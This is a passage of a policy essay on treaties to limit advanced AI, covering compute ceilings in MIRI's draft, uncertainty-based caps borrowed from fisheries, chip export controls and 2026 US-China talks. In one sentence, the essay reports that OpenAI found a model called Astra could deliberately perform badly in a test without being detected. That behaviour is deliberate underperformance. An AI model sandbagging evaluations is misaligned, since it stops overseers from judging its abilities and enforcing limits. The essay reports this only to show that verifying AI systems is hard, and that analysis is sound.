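|---|---|---|
| Training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations | Scher and colleagues | How much computing power the developer used |
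| More than 16 advanced chips outside a monitored site | Scher and colleagues | How many chips are there |
| AI with authority to launch nuclear weapons | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | How the chain of command works |
| AI that can copy itself without permission | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | What the system does in tests |
| AI that finds security flaws consistently faster than defenders can fix them | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | How attackers and defenders compare |
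| A yearly extinction risk above 1 in 100 million | Russell | A probability |

Only the last trigger needs a probability, but inspection gets harder further down the table. Counting chips requires access to a building. To check whether a system can copy itself, inspectors need a test that the system cannot deliberately fail, and OpenAI found that Astra could do badly in a test without detection. Comparing attackers with defenders requires judgement, and two governments could honestly reach different answers.

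The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. If each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the sixteen together would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A developer who wanted to finish much sooner would need far more chips, and a larger collection would be easier to find.

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also relied on a limit on computing power. An inspector can check a count of operations against a limit without estimating any probability. But somebody first has to choose the limit, and Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They set their limits low because they think a limit that was too high would do far more harm than one that was too low.

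### Who has to prove what

Under MIRI's draft, anyone could train a system using fewer than 10²² operations without approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would need approval, and inspectors would monitor the work. Above 10²⁴, no developer could get approval, however good its evidence.

Inspectors would also check that the permitted runs used only approved methods, which the agreement could list. As with waste under the London Protocol, a new training method would be forbidden until the members added it to the list.

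The default is therefore to wait while nobody knows the answer. The members might end the halt once researchers had spent years successfully solving problems of controlling AI and there was an established consensus that their methods would work for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that people would lose some benefits during the halt, though the draft would still let them use existing AI and develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

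The Global Call is less definite. Under it, governments would license advanced systems and require safety audits, which would put some of the burden on developers, but a licensing office would still need a rule for inconclusive audits.

### A limit that falls as uncertainty grows

Fisheries managers leave a wider margin when they know less about a stock, and an AI agreement could do the same when limiting the size of training runs. Managers multiply the limit below which a stock is in danger to get a higher threshold. Because training becomes dangerous above some size, a regulator would instead divide that size to set a lower cap.

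Suppose experts' best estimate is that training becomes dangerous at 10²⁷ operations, a figure invented for this example. They think there is about a two in three chance that the true point is within a certain factor of that estimate, in either direction. If σ is the natural logarithm of the factor, the formula from fisheries gives

ceiling = 10²⁷ ÷ e^(1.645σ)

That ceiling leaves a 5 per cent chance that the true danger point is lower, so a permitted run could be dangerous. Managers may accept that chance for a fish stock, but few people would accept it for extinction. Replacing 1.645 with 4.753 reduces the chance to one in a million.

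| Experts trust their estimate to within a factor of | Ceiling with a 5% chance of being too high | Ceiling with a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²² |
| 100 | 5.1 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so it would be legal under the ceiling of 2.3 × 10²⁵ but illegal under the next lower one. At the 5 per cent level, the formula would give MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ if experts trusted the invented estimate to within a factor of about 70.

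The bottom right figure, 3.1 × 10¹⁷ operations, is absurdly low. One modern AI chip could perform that many in about five minutes, so the rule would forbid nearly all training. A sliding limit becomes a ban when experts know very little and the harm is bad enough to call for a tiny chance of error.

The formula would still give developers a reason to pay for research into where the danger begins. But biologists estimate σ from catch records, whereas an AI regulator would have to rely on experts' opinions. At the 5 per cent level, the ceiling would be 14 times higher if the experts claimed to be right within a factor of 2 than if they claimed a factor of 10. Anyone with access could check a count against the ceiling, but the ceiling itself would be based on a subjective probability.

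### Changing the limit

A limit on computing power goes out of date quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. After three years, the danger point in the example would have dropped from 10²⁷ to 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations, and the ceiling would have to drop from 2.3 × 10²⁵ to about 8 × 10²³ to give the same protection. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

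MIRI's draft would also restrict research by forbidding work on more efficient general-purpose AI. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. This is feasible partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. But it is the most intrusive part of the plan, and Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

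Members would also need a way to revise the numbers. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority could bind every member. MIRI's draft gives control to a council that would begin with only the United States and China, because a small council can act quickly. But if both had to approve a change, either could block a tighter limit. To avoid this, the ceiling could fall by two-thirds every year unless both governments agreed to hold it, so disagreement would lead to more caution.

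### Countries that stay out

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. A treaty between the two would therefore gain some time, but a long halt would need almost every country to join.

Members of the Montreal Protocol refused to trade controlled chemicals with non-members. The equivalent for AI is a ban on exporting advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to non-members. Few companies can supply either. The draft also offers members access to computing power for permitted uses. If a country tried to build superintelligence, members would first impose sanctions, and if those failed, they could "disrupt" the project by other means. No environmental treaty goes that far, and a threat of force could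 start the war that some of these governments fear.

Export controls will also lose force. The United States already restricts chip sales to China to stay ahead, and in mid-November 2026 it tightened the rules to cover Chinese customers who rent computing power abroad. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was ordering few of the chips it may still buy because it is trying to build its own. He thought China was many years behind. Once it catches up, neither country could stop outsiders from getting chips without the other's help.

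### Where governments stand

In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen nine days later, officials had not yet settled how the incident channel would work, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported.

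After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI act alone in major military actions. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, and that they have not decided which actions count as major. Until they do, it is unclear when the ban on AI acting alone would apply.

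Trump told the same summit that AI was "almost completely good" and that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it. Xi asked for closer coordination on safety, but he has not publicly offered to limit training either.

In the United States, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord at the end of September. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that he called it morally binding and that he does not think anyone can hold back AI's development. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) lists the deadlines the White House announced in December. By 31 December the companies are to set up internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and publish a timetable for controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. By 31 January 2027 they are to set minimum standards for those controls and try to hold the first meetings of independent board committees that will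 judge whether the companies have complied. None of these commitments sets a level of ability or risk at which a company must stop.

The American government can stop a release. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline, and one returned in limited form after safeguards were in place, as Scribner reports. Some members of Congress want to go much further, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, who in November called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

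### How well the environmental comparison holds

No army needed CFCs to win a war, but Bessent says American companies must keep their lead in AI as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and an analyst told VOA that China's army wants AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. After Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, Amodei wrote that AI models had become tools of "global and national strategic consequence". The Montreal Protocol also had the support of a company with a substitute to sell. Nobody sells a cheap replacement for a system that can write software and find security flaws, so AI looks more like methyl bromide than CFCs.

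Cheating would also be harder to see. Scientists can measure CFCs in the air, while a training run happens inside a building and can look much like ordinary use of the same chips. Japan exceeded its tuna quota for years, even though inspectors can watch fishing from a ship or an aircraft. But the largest training runs need large amounts of electricity and thousands of expensive chips from a handful of suppliers. Scher and colleagues would trace chips through sales records, power use and surprise inspections. They doubt that large secret government sites exist yet, so tracing would be easier now than later. Because they expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips, they would give inspectors physical access.

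A single successful violation would matter much more under an AI agreement than under the Montreal Protocol. The ozone layer would still have gained most of the benefit if a tenth of CFC producers had cheated, but if one developer built a superintelligence that nobody could control, everyone else's compliance would not protect anyone.

Arms control is a closer comparison in this respect. The Global Call points out that governments negotiated treaties on nuclear and biological weapons during the Cold War, and that countries have since destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention. So rivals can agree to give up weapons. But the biological treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining it. The chemical treaty is the better model for AI because it has inspectors.

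### Whether governments must agree on the odds first

Governments can sign the same treaty without agreeing on how likely extinction is. Suppose two governments each consider extinction 50 times as bad as giving up the benefits of advanced AI. Each gains from a halt that removes the risk if it puts the chance of extinction above 2 per cent. A government that puts the chance at 3 per cent and one that puts it at 30 per cent can therefore both sign, without disclosing their estimates. Governments can also sign for different reasons. Scher and colleagues expect some countries to support a halt because they fear unemployment, cyberattacks or a rival's power, even if they think people could control superintelligence. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons, though they had not agreed on how likely a machine was to launch them by mistake.

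This argument works only if each government is above its own break-even point. A president who considers AI almost entirely good is probably below it, and a well-designed trigger will not change his mind.

Critics could reply that a treaty without agreed odds only postpones the dispute until someone wants to use the trigger. Countries can easily agree to terms like "serious incident" and "major military action" because each side can read them as it likes. A limit on the number of operations is less open to interpretation, but members would still argue over the number at every review. The country behind would want a limit low enough to stop the country ahead, which would want one that preserved its lead. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on how to model AI risk, so the two sides would have no shared method for settling the argument. Scher and colleagues also foresee leaders comparing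 probabilities when they weigh the risk that a rival is secretly building superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building it themselves.

The critics are right about reviews, but the dispute would do less damage if the limit became stricter whenever governments deadlocked. Governments could then start with a number that neither side could justify precisely. They would most need a shared view of the risk at the end, when one of them claimed the danger had passed and asked to lift the halt.
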